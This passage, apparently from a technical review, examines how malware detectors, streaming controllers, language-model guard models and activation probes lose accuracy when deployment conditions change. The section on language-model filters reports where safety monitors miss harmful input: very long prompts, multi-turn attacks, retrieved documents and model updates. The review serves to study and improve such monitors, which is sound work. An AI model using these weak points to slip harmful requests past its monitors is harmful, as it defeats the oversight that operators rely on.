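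That success did not carry over to other networks. Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Wild*, placed streaming servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai and paid 11,156 people in 93 countries to watch. They compared BBA and a 2019 version of Fugu with Maguro and Unagi, two controllers that Patel's team had trained in simulation on Puffer's recordings. Maguro and Unagi stalled less than Fugu on Puffer. On the new servers, their stalled time was 3.8 and 3.6 times Fugu's, respectively, and in São Paulo it exceeded 3% of viewing time. BBA, which came last on Puffer, matched Fugu on stalls but had lower picture quality.

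Even Fugu stalled 86% more in São Paulo than in Ohio, but its results varied far less from place to place than those of Maguro and Unagi. Hoffman and colleagues attribute this consistency to Fugu's mixed design, in which the learned part makes only one prediction and the conventional planner does the rest.

Hoffman and colleagues also suspect that Puffer's audience has become unrepresentative. Fugu's stalled time on Puffer fell by about half between February 2019 and February 2025 without retraining. They infer that viewers with poor connections stopped coming back. Faster home connections could also explain some of the improvement. Either way, a controller tested on Puffer today faces easier conditions than one tested in 2019.

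These results are preliminary. The four locations supplied 510 hours of video, or about 21 days, of which Mumbai supplied only 20 hours. Yan and colleagues estimated that it takes about two years of video to distinguish two controllers whose true performance differs by 15%. Detecting a nearly fourfold difference takes much less, so the overall finding about Maguro and Unagi is credible, but the ranking in any one city is less certain. Viewers also watched for less than three minutes on average, so the results may be weak evidence about long sessions.

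### From a sandbox to a real computer

Developers of malware detectors usually collect their examples in a sandbox, an isolated computer for running suspicious programs safely. The sandbox records each program's actions, such as creating files or starting other programs, in a list called a trace. A neural network then learns to tell malicious traces from harmless ones. Running every program in a sandbox first would take too long on a customer's computer, so the detector has to judge traces from the computer itself, which security engineers call an endpoint.

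Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, measured how much accuracy detectors lose through this change. They obtained about a million traces that an antivirus company had recorded on its customers' Windows computers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The traces came from about 25,000 harmless programs and 900 malicious ones, none of which the company's earlier checks could classify. For comparison, the team gathered traces of about 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes. They trained three published types of detector on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones.

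| Training traces | Test traces | Malware detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Same sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Real computers | about 17% |
| Real computers | Real computers | about 49% |

These figures are for the best of the three detectors, which was also the simplest. It counts pairs of neighbouring items in a trace and otherwise ignores order. Detection fell even between two sandboxes. Detectors trained in one caught at most 70% of malware in the other, and at most 49% when the team swapped the two. Detection also falls when detectors move from real computers to sandboxes, where they catch only 9% to 21% of malware on Kaya and colleagues' public leaderboard. How well a detector works therefore depends on whether its training data match the place of use, not simply on whether the traces are real.

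Resetting the threshold would not prevent this loss, because the 17% was measured after a reset. Kaya and colleagues report each detector's detection rate on real computers at the threshold that gives 1% false alarms on that test data. The scores themselves separated malicious from harmless programs less well, and the probability that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one fell from 99% in the sandbox to 78% on real computers. A filter that kept its old threshold would usually have had a different false alarm rate as well.

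The 17% also overstates what a developer with only sandbox data could expect, because the team trained many versions of each detector and reported the ones that did best on real computers. The versions that did best in their own sandbox detected 11% on real computers. Choosing versions by their results in a second, unfamiliar sandbox raised this to 14%.

### Why detection fell

About 30 percentage points of the loss come from the order in which antivirus products apply their checks. They first use lists of known malware and inspections of program files, which classify most programs. Only the rest reach the detector that monitors behaviour, so its inputs are a much harder mix than its developers tested it on. For example, malware from no known family made up 4.8% of the malware in the sandbox test but 23.8% on real computers. In the sandbox, the detector caught 96% of malware from known families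 but only 38% of this generic kind.

To measure the effect, Kaya and colleagues resampled the sandbox test until its malware families had the same proportions as those on real computers. Detection fell from 93% to 63%, although every trace still came from the sandbox. The remaining drop, from 63% to 17%, must have other causes. This split is approximate because the team matched only the malware, and harmless programs were also harder to classify on real computers. Updates to Microsoft's antivirus program were a common problem because they make sensitive changes to a computer. Even a detector trained on real computers gave them two and a half times the average score for harmless programs.

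The order of the checks also affects how much a low detection rate matters to customers. Suppose the earlier checks stop 95% of malware. A behavioural detector that catches 17% of the remainder raises the total to 95.9%, and one that catches 49% raises it to 97.5%. The first detector adds very little, but although it misses 83% of the malware that reaches it, that is only about 4% of all malware.

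Much of the remaining loss comes from the uniformity of sandboxes. Kaya and colleagues measured the difference between pairs of traces on a scale where values near 0 mean nearly identical. For programs from the makers of the Opera browser, the average difference was 0.05 in one sandbox and 0.07 in the other, but 0.69 between real computers. A detector trained on such similar traces can succeed by learning details of the sandbox. One of the sandboxes apparently came with a Chinese web browser installed, and some malware attached itself to that browser. The browser appeared in the traces of 9% of programs in this sandbox, all of them malicious, but only 0.2% of programs on real computers, none of them malicious. The team found more than 100 such accidental clues. Training on both sandboxes together hardly helped, because even their combined traces were much less varied than those from real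 computers.

Sandboxes also miss some normal behaviour. On real computers, the launcher for the game platform Roblox either downloaded files or started a game, depending on what the user clicked. Neither sandbox recorded a game starting, so a detector trained on their data had no examples of this normal use.

Some malware hides from sandboxes by stopping early when it detects one, which leaves a very short trace. Detectors trained on these traces learn another false clue, that a short trace suggests malware. On real computers, about 20% of traces contain fewer than ten actions, and these are no more likely to be malicious than longer ones. This is a concept shift, and its separate contribution to the loss is hard to measure. Detection on real computers was 20% for families that seemed to hide from the sandbox and 23% for the others, but the two groups had only 49 and 120 malicious programs,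 so the difference could easily be chance. In the sandbox, detection was higher for the families that seemed to hide (90% against 83%), which is stronger evidence that the detector uses short traces as a clue.

### Attempts to repair the detector

Kaya and colleagues first tried to make the detector decline to judge unfamiliar traces. They added a second score for how unusual a trace looked and set its threshold to reject 10% of traces in the sandbox. On real computers, the same threshold rejected 53% of malicious traces and 39% of harmless ones. The rejection rate for harmless traces was nearly four times the rate set in the sandbox.

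With rejection, the detector caught a larger share of the malware it still judged, but the improvement wasn't enough. At the strictest setting, it caught 26% of that malware, compared with 17% when it judged every trace. But it rejected 68 of every 100 malicious traces and caught only about eight of the remaining 32. The rejected traces would need a further check, as would the 46 of every 100 harmless traces it also rejected. In earlier research on malware that evolves over time, such methods had rejected mostly malware. Here harmless programs looked unfamiliar too, because the whole environment had changed.

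When the team then gave all malware families equal weight in training, detection on real computers fell slightly, to 16%. Matching the mix of families found on those computers raised it to 20%. Like reweighting old errors, this correction requires some knowledge of the new environment.

They next added invariant learning, which encourages a model to ignore differences between environments. The model converts each trace into a list of numbers, and training normally adjusts the model to reduce its classification errors. Invariant learning adds a second aim, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

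classification loss − α × average similarity

where the similarity is between the lists for two traces of the same program from different environments, and α sets how much this aim counts. If a clue appears in only one sandbox, relying on it makes the two lists differ, so the model has a reason to ignore it. With the best value of α, detection rose from 20% to 22%. For detectors trained on real computers, the team paired traces from different customers and also allowed for doubtful labels, which together raised detection from 49% to 52%.

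The gain from invariant learning is small enough to question. The test contained about 400 malicious programs, so the rise from 20.0% to 21.6% is about six programs. The team also chose α by its results on the same test, and other values gave between 19.1% and 20.6%. Most of the improvement over the original 17% came from correcting the mix of malware.

On Kaya and colleagues' leaderboard, the repaired detector catches 69% of malware in its own sandbox, while the original catches 93%. The repaired detector works better on real computers, but a developer who judged the two by the usual sandbox test would have discarded it.

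More data from real computers would probably help, but with diminishing returns. The detection rate was 35% after training on a quarter of the available real traces, 41% on half and 46% on all of them. An antivirus company has far more data, so its detectors may do better than the study suggests. The traces come from a single company's customers and date from 2018, and attacks have changed since then.

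Newer measurements on real computers are hard to find. In January 2026, the leaderboard still listed only the team's own six entries, although it was open to submissions from others. *Trident* (2026) tests language models as malware detectors, but on reports from sandboxes. Google's Gemini 3 recognised 96% of malware and wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless programs, but those figures don't measure how it would perform on a customer's computer. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) examines whether intrusion detectors in industrial settings can be trained on one host and protect others with different platforms and configurations. According to the paper, such portability "has not been well studied".

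### What each method can establish

Google's records come from machines doing real work, so they give a realistic picture of how large prediction errors are across a fleet. They are weaker evidence about what causes the errors, because jobs were not assigned to server types at random. Amber and Quartz have different hardware, but they may also have run different jobs. Engineers would have to run the same jobs on both to separate the two effects. The bandwidth study tested predictions that were not used to control anything, so it cannot detect the shift that a filter causes by changing which actions a system takes.

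A randomised trial such as Puffer includes that effect, because each controller runs on real connections, where its choices affect what happens next. Viewers are assigned to controllers at random, so a large enough difference in stalling can be attributed to the controllers. But the trial compares them in only one environment, so its ranking can be correct for Puffer and wrong for São Paulo, as Hoffman and colleagues found. Trials also expose some people to the worse option, which is easier to justify when the risk is a stalled video than when it is a malware infection.

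For rare attacks, researchers usually train a detector on one collection of labelled examples and test it on another. This cross-dataset test takes few resources and exposes nobody to harm. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reviews such tests for detectors that monitor network traffic and concludes that failure across datasets is a recurring property of the field. However, two datasets usually differ in several ways at once, such as the devices, the mix of traffic and the method of labelling, so a simple cross-dataset test measures the total loss for one pair of datasets without identifying which difference caused it. Kaya and colleagues could investigate the causes further because they resampled the malware families and compared traces of the same programs in different places. The cause determines which repair is worth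 trying, since new weights can correct for a changed mix of malware but cannot supply behaviour that no sandbox recorded.

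## Do filters on language models fail when the deployment changes?

Filters on language models, like malware detectors, can lose accuracy when used outside the setting their labelled examples came from. Which changes affect a filter depends on its input. A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a second language model that reads a prompt or a reply and labels it safe or unsafe. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the activations of the model it protects, which are the numbers that model computes internally as it processes text.

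To build a simple probe, engineers run a few hundred labelled prompts through the model and record the activations at one layer, which gives a list *x* of several thousand numbers per prompt. They choose weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the score *w*·*x* + *b* is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed *x*. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that a guard model as capable as the model it protects could double the cost of every request.

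Most studies of these filters report the AUC, the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so if every score drops by the same amount, it stays the same even though the old threshold misses more harmful inputs.

### New kinds of prompt

A probe's threshold can fail on a different set of prompts even if the model stays the same. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for four models on 450 prompts from XSTest, a collection in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words (killing a Python process, killing a person), and tested them on prompts from OR-Bench. The AUC fell from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34%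 of the unsafe OR-Bench prompts, because the probes gave the OR-Bench prompts lower scores.

At their default score threshold of zero, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the unsafe OR-Bench prompts. They also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. An operator who checked for false alarms only on ordinary instructions would therefore have found almost none. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful.

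*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) compares probes of several designs, trained on English and tested on other languages. Among probes with equal accuracy on familiar data, those that read the activations after a task-specific prompt was added did at least as well on unfamiliar data as plain probes. This comparison can help an operator choose a design, but not estimate how many harmful prompts a particular probe would miss in a new language.

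### A new application

A general-purpose guard model also lacks information about what an application is for. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs on its customer-facing assistants. The filter checks requests and replies against two written lists for each assistant, one of the kinds of request it should handle and one of the kinds it should refuse. On the team's own benchmark, a generic language-model guard wrongly approved 25.0% of inputs, while Persona Guardrail wrongly approved 4.7%. Detection of out-of-domain requests, such as asking a ride-booking assistant for medical advice, rose from 57.3% to 93.5%. Many such requests are harmless, so part of the improvement is in keeping assistants on topic.

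The team describes the rates of wrong blocks and wrong approvals in production as "very low", but its account of how it keeps the lists up to date is more useful to other operators. The team combines a list of permitted requests with a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can foresee every legitimate request and a permitted list alone blocks too much. The lists become outdated whenever developers change an assistant's prompts, tools or data sources. A language model drafts the first list of permitted requests from the assistant's code. The filter then runs in shadow mode, where it classifies live traffic without blocking anything, and the team adds legitimate requests that the draft omitted.

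*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) adapts a guard model to its application without retraining it. Users report some of the model's mistakes, and from time to time a language model turns the reports into general written rules. One such rule is that sharing public information is acceptable even for people in confidential jobs. If similar cases have opposite labels, the system adds narrower rules for them. The guard model then receives the relevant rules along with each new input.

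The main danger is a broad rule based on one or two reports. For each general rule, LiSA counts the supporting cases, *s*, and the contradicting cases, *c*, starting with the reports that produced the rule. It models the rule's unknown accuracy with the distribution Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*), and uses the rule only if a low quantile of that distribution exceeds a threshold. With the 5% quantile, a rule that has never been contradicted scores 0.22 if it has one supporting case and 0.87 if it has twenty.

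In simulated deployments on three benchmarks of privacy and harmful actions, LiSA outperformed both the unmodified guard and other methods that store past cases. It remained robust when 20% of the reported labels were randomly wrong. However, the simulations supplied reports only for mistakes, and errors in real reports may not be random. People may complain more readily about a wrongful refusal than about a harmful answer they had asked for, which would make the rules more permissive.

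### Retrieved documents

Many applications search a document collection and add the results to the user's question before the model answers. If the guard model also receives this longer text, harmless documents can change its classification. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without five related Wikipedia passages. On average, adding the passages changed the classification of the question in 10.9% of cases, and 72% of these changes were from correct to incorrect.

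Flip rates varied widely around the average, from 3% to 24%, with Llama Guard 4 the highest. About nine in ten of its flips were from right to wrong, so adding the passages made it miss roughly 19 more of every 100 harmful questions. The order changed when the guards judged replies instead of questions. Llama Guard 4 became the most stable of the three Llama Guards, and the smaller gpt-oss model went from the second most stable of all five guards to the least stable. A guard's test results on questions are therefore weak evidence of its reliability on replies.

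Across about 54,000 replies from eight language models, verdicts flipped in 8.4% of cases on average. The team labelled 150 of these flips by hand and judged that 64% went from right to wrong. One passage caused almost as many flips as ten, and unrelated passages caused flips too, so neither length nor relevance explains most of the effect. More reasoning effort and a prompt that explained the situation each helped only slightly. An application could show the guard only the user's question, but the guard would then miss anything harmful in the documents.

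She and her colleagues tested encyclopedia passages. They did not test the output of tools such as web browsers or databases, which often looks quite different from prose. They also did not change the guarded model's system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives it.

### Longer inputs and conversations

For probes, length can matter much more. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes without long prompts and set the thresholds on short ones. The long test prompts contained whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The team also used three Gemini models as guards for comparison, and the table includes two of them.

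| Filter | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
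| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as guard | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as guard | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% |

The simplest probe averages its score over every token. A harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes about one nine-thousandth of that average, so the surrounding code outweighs it. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but enough harmless tokens still outweigh the harmful ones. Taking the highest running average avoids this problem but causes many false alarms, including on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

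The team's preferred design applies attention within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. It handled long prompts nearly as well as a probe trained on them, which took 22 times the resources to train. Guard models also missed long attacks, with the small Flash Lite missing over half and the larger Flash missing 6%.

Most probes still performed poorly on multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious over several messages. The training data included such conversations, so unfamiliarity cannot be the whole reason. The conversations were synthetic, so the miss rates for real ones may differ.

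### A replaced or fine-tuned model

When operators replace the protected model, a guard model still receives ordinary text, but a probe may receive activations whose values mean something different. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and found that they did no better than chance, even though the two separately trained models have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length.

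Probes do much better when the new model is derived from the old one. Tsatsos moved his four probes to a chat version of each model and to a version trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. On XSTest, the AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction in activation space that separates safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The default threshold transferred less well. At that threshold, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the reasoning models, compared with 29% to 42% on the original models.

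Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found worse results for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. He trained probes on two models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. He then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes, counting each combination of model, probe target, update, layer and random seed as one case. After fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains small add-on matrices, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases and ended below 0.70 in 14%.

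The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Across all of Duan's updates, scores fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that detect requests the model should refuse. The refusal probes used XSTest, the same collection Tsatsos used. Duan also gave six fixed layers equal weight, whereas Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on the original model. This suggests that whether a probe keeps working after the model changes depends on what it detects and which layer it reads, so success with one probe is weak evidence about another on the same model.

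New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so fine-tuning seems to move the relevant information without destroying it. Duan used this to repair old probes without new labels. He ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. Of the 216 cases he tested, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. He counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUC or reached 0.70, which is lenient, but the probes for personal information returned to about their original 0.855. Both criteria use the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, so operators would still have to check the threshold.

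Bakker and Louizos have a method for transferring a probe between unrelated models. They describe each text by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed reference prompts. Both models process the same reference prompts, so a probe trained on these angles in one model can be used on the other. On two collections of prompts, the AUC for detecting unsafe replies was 0.949 and 0.875 on the model the probe was trained on, and 0.864 and 0.836 after transfer to another model. In a separate test on trivia questions, changing the wording of the prompt made little difference.

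The method was less reliable on some newer models. On the first collection, the AUC fell to 0.63 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 for gpt-oss-20B. These two figures are very uncertain because at most 5% of the newer models' replies were unsafe, or about ten in a test set of 200. In a mathematics test, a transferred probe for wrong answers performed near chance on gpt-oss-20B. A probe trained on that model reached 0.785, so the information was present but the transferred probe did not detect it.

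### Lower precision and different hardware

Operators often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. This rarely did much harm to Duan's probes. In 840 cases covering several methods, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% and never ended below 0.70. Combining quantisation with fine-tuning was the most harmful update Duan tried, with drops of that size in 54% of cases.

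The arithmetic can also change when the weights are the same. Computers round the results of long sums, and the rounding depends on the number format and on how many requests the hardware processes together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied both for three models and compared each probe's verdicts on the same texts. The verdict changed in 0.08% of cases when the probe read the prompt and in 2.8% when it read the 20th token of the model's reply.

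The difference arose because rounding sometimes changed the reply. In a common 16-bit format, changing only the number of requests processed together gave a different 20th token in a quarter of cases. Where the recorded tokens of two replies differed, 12.9% of verdicts at the 20th token changed, compared with 0.15% where they matched. About as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other, so overall accuracy moved by only 0.3 percentage points and did not reflect most of the changes. One model, Gemma-3-4B, failed completely in another 16-bit format because its activations exceeded the largest number the format can represent.

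Khatri's probes detected spam and the sentiment of film reviews, which are probably easier to separate than harmful and harmless requests. Some comparisons changed the graphics processor and the number format together, so the effect of the processor alone is unknown. Neither Khatri nor Duan tested guard models. In Khatri's data, the model's choice of next token changed about 15 times as often as a probe's verdict, so a guard model that outputs its verdict as a token could be more sensitive to a change in deployment than a probe.

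### Training for the shift in advance

Some robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A probe on such a model can estimate, moment by moment, whether the current attempt will fail. An existing method, SAFE, uses conformal prediction on successful past attempts to set an alarm threshold that varies over the course of the task. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, kept this design but changed the data. They added distracting objects or clutter to the scene, reworded the instruction, ran the robot again, and used the new attempts to train the probe and set the threshold.

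They tested the result under stronger changes, including new objects, new tasks and different lighting on a real robot arm. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over nine settings of the tolerated error rate. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.

| Robot model and setting | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
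| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE every time, but on the real π0 robot it scored well below a rule that always predicts failure. That rule scores highly because more than half of the attempts failed, but it would be useless in practice because it would also stop every successful attempt. SAFECAST's low score still means that it missed many failures or raised many false alarms.

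It is unclear whether changing the training data or the calibration data helped more on that robot. Changing only the training data raised the F1 score to 0.58, more than changing both did, while changing only the calibration data raised it to 0.45. But by a second measure, based on detections and false alarms across the nine settings, changing the calibration data helped more. The approach also relies on designers guessing roughly what kinds of change the robot will meet.

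### Judging consequences

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that better classifiers will not be enough for language models that act as agents, because harm depends on what an action leads to. An agent's purchase can look harmless in text and still empty a bank account. Refusing to act can also be unsafe, for example when an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. They therefore train a guard on outcomes and give it a fallback policy, like that of a safety filter in control engineering. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) similarly argue in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that a conversation in therapy or teaching can gradually become harmful even if each reply is acceptable.

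Pandya and colleagues' guard, ReGuard, is a small language model that learns to approximate the safety value function by trial and error in a simulator. In the driving test, it reads a written description of a car's position and nearby obstacles, then steers left, right or straight on. Driving by itself, it reached the goal safely in 77% of trials, compared with 40% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85% for a policy with direct access to the simulator's true state.

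The team then used ReGuard to supervise three other language models as they drove. For comparison, they trained a guard in the style of Llama Guard to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. That guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the trial whenever it raised an alarm. The car reached its goal no more often than without a guard. Adding a fallback policy helped little, since an alarm one step before a crash usually comes too late. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models. However, it overestimated its own fallback, detecting only 56% of the actions from which the fallback would fail to recover.

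The shopping test gives weaker support. An agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. In one trial, the cart started at $469.89. An unguarded Llama model left in a $101.99 item and ended at $118.98, while ReGuard removed the four most expensive items and the cheapest one and ended at $40.94. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the unguarded Llama models succeeded with four or five. However, GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without extra training for this task, and eight carts are too few to separate methods that differ by two or three successes.

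ReGuard worked with three different drivers because it uses descriptions of the situation rather than the driver's activations, so it may still work when the driver is replaced. But it learned the consequences of actions from a simulator. If a real car responded differently to steering, ReGuard's judgements could be wrong, like those of the racing filter that assumed too much tyre friction. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks lack a simulator with reliable safety outcomes, and that their guard works only for the definition of failure it was trained on.

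## How can a filter recognise an input unlike its calibration data?

Many of the filters described so far gave ordinary-looking scores to kinds of input missing from their data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector adds a second check. It measures how unusual an input is, and if the result exceeds a threshold, the system stops relying on the filter's score.

Designers normally set the detector's threshold on familiar data, because they have no examples of unforeseen inputs. Gohil and colleagues, who studied Google's servers, used the 90th percentile of the training data's scores, so their detectors flag one training input in ten. This method lets designers choose the false-alarm rate on familiar inputs, but they cannot know what share of unfamiliar inputs the detector will miss until such inputs arrive.

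### Distance from the familiar data

The simplest detector stores the average of the training inputs, μ, and measures the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from μ to each new input *x*. This takes one multiplication per feature and almost no memory. But it treats every feature separately, so it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values.

Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account. Its square is

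*d*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. A deviation counts for more if it goes in a direction in which the training data hardly vary.

Suppose a detector reads a server's processor use and memory bandwidth use. In the training data, both average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and their correlation is 0.9, so busy processors nearly always go with busy memory. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the two deviations from average, in standard deviations. The formula becomes

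*d*² = (*z*₁² − 1.8 *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / 0.19.

The table compares two readings. If the training data are normally distributed, the 90th percentile is about 22.9 points for Euclidean distance and 2.15 for Mahalanobis distance.

| Processor use | Memory bandwidth use | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 28.3 (flagged) | 2.05 (passed) |
| 60% | 40% | 14.1 (passed) | 4.47 (flagged) |

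The 70/70 reading comes from a busy server that follows the usual pattern, and about 12% of training readings have a larger Mahalanobis distance. In the 60/40 reading, each value is only one standard deviation from average, but the combination is so rare that only about one training reading in 22,000 would have a larger distance. Euclidean distance gets both readings wrong.

The choice of distance also matters on real data. Gohil and colleagues applied both distances to recorded storage requests, with both thresholds at the 90th percentile of the training data. On average, Euclidean distance flagged 5.22% of requests and Mahalanobis distance flagged 17.25%, so at least 12% of requests were unusual only by Mahalanobis distance. Both rates differed from the 10% expected for data like the training data.

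Mahalanobis distance takes more computation, because the number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of features. Both distances also assume that familiar data form a single cloud around μ. If a service has one pattern by day and another by night, μ may lie in the empty space between them, and an unfamiliar reading at μ would get a distance of zero.

A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this assumption. It stores the training inputs and scores a new input by its distance to the *k*-th closest one, so it has to search the stored inputs every time. If *k* is 1, a single stray record, perhaps from an outage, is enough to make similar inputs pass.

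A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the training data. It accepts *x* if

Σ *a*ᵢ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) ≥ *b*

where *K* measures the similarity of two inputs and training sets the weights *a*ᵢ and the limit *b*. Most weights end up at zero, so the detector has to store only the remaining records. Its weakness is the width of *K*. If similarity fades too slowly with distance, the boundary encloses empty regions, and if it fades too fast, the detector flags almost everything new.

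Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a one-class SVM to guard Pensieve, the video controller that lost its advantage on the Puffer website. At each step, their detector computes the average and standard deviation of the ten latest network speeds. It classifies a window of several such pairs (five for real networks), and the system stops using Pensieve only after three unusual windows in a row, so that a single odd measurement doesn't trigger a switch. The detector's only input is network speed, so it would miss a change in delay that left the speed the same.

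### Density and reconstruction

A density model estimates each input's probability density under the training distribution, *p*(*x*), and flags inputs for which *p*(*x*) is low. For a single normal distribution, log *p*(*x*) is a constant minus *d*²/2, where *d* is the Mahalanobis distance, so the model ranks inputs exactly as that distance does. A Gaussian mixture combines several normal distributions, which lets it handle the day and night patterns. A normalising flow uses a neural network to transform complicated data into a simple distribution whose density is easy to compute.

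When a detector reads many features, an input can have a high density and still be atypical. Suppose a detector reads 100 independent features, each normally distributed. Nearly all familiar inputs then lie between 8 and 12 standard deviations from the average, because 100 small deviations add up. An input with every feature exactly at its average has the highest density of all, but such an input almost never occurs in normal use. If a faulty monitoring tool reported only averages, its output would pass both the density check and the Mahalanobis check.

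A filter can also use a reconstruction model such as an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it from them. The autoencoder learns to rebuild familiar inputs, so a large difference between an input and its rebuilt version suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

In the server example, the single number that best summarises the two features is the position along the line where they are equal. A 60/40 reading comes back as 50/50, an error of 14.1, while a 70/70 reading comes back unchanged. But a 100/100 reading also comes back unchanged, so the method misses it even though it is five standard deviations above average on both features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of detectors for safety engineers, describes a remedy that adds the Mahalanobis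 distance of the compressed version. That distance is 5.1 for the 100/100 reading, so the combined detector would catch it.

### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting values. The models make similar predictions where data are plentiful, because they have to fit the same examples. Where data are missing, their predictions depend more on the random starting values and tend to differ. The detector uses the size of this disagreement as its score.

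Rotman and colleagues built two such detectors for Pensieve, with five models each. One ensemble consists of controllers, and each controller gives a probability for every possible compression level. The detector discards the two controllers furthest from the average and computes

*U* = Σᵢ KL(πᵢ ‖ π̄)

where πᵢ is the set of probabilities from controller *i* and π̄ is the average. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they separate. The other ensemble predicts future performance, and its score is the total distance of the predictions from their average. In both cases, the system switches away from Pensieve when the score has varied too much over the last five steps for long enough.

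Training and running five models takes five times as much compute as training and running one. The five also share their training data and design, so they can all make the same mistake. If every record in the training data shows latency rising in proportion to load, all five models may predict the same proportional rise at loads that would overload a real server.

A single Bayesian neural network can produce the disagreement between predictions. It learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, so each random draw of weights gives a slightly different prediction. Gohil and colleagues kept drawing weights for their server model until the standard deviation of the predictions changed by no more than 5%. Some versions compute the spread in a single pass but use more memory.

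The result depends on the designer's starting assumptions about the weights. It also depends on approximations, such as ensembles, because exact calculation is impractical for large networks. Hodge and colleagues consider these approximations adequate for testing and for systems with modest safety requirements, but not for most safety-critical systems in operation.

The Bayesian approach has the advantage of expressing its spread in the same units as the prediction. An engineer can decide how many gigabytes per second of uncertainty a design can tolerate, but has no similar way to decide whether a distance of 4.47 is too large.

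### Missing knowledge and noise

Predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and shrinks with more data. Noise is variation that remains however much data the model has, such as the latency of a service whose customers arrive in unpredictable bursts. If each model *w* in an ensemble predicts both an average μ_*w*(*x*) and a noise variance σ²_*w*(*x*), then

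total variance = average of σ²_*w*(*x*) + variance of μ_*w*(*x*).

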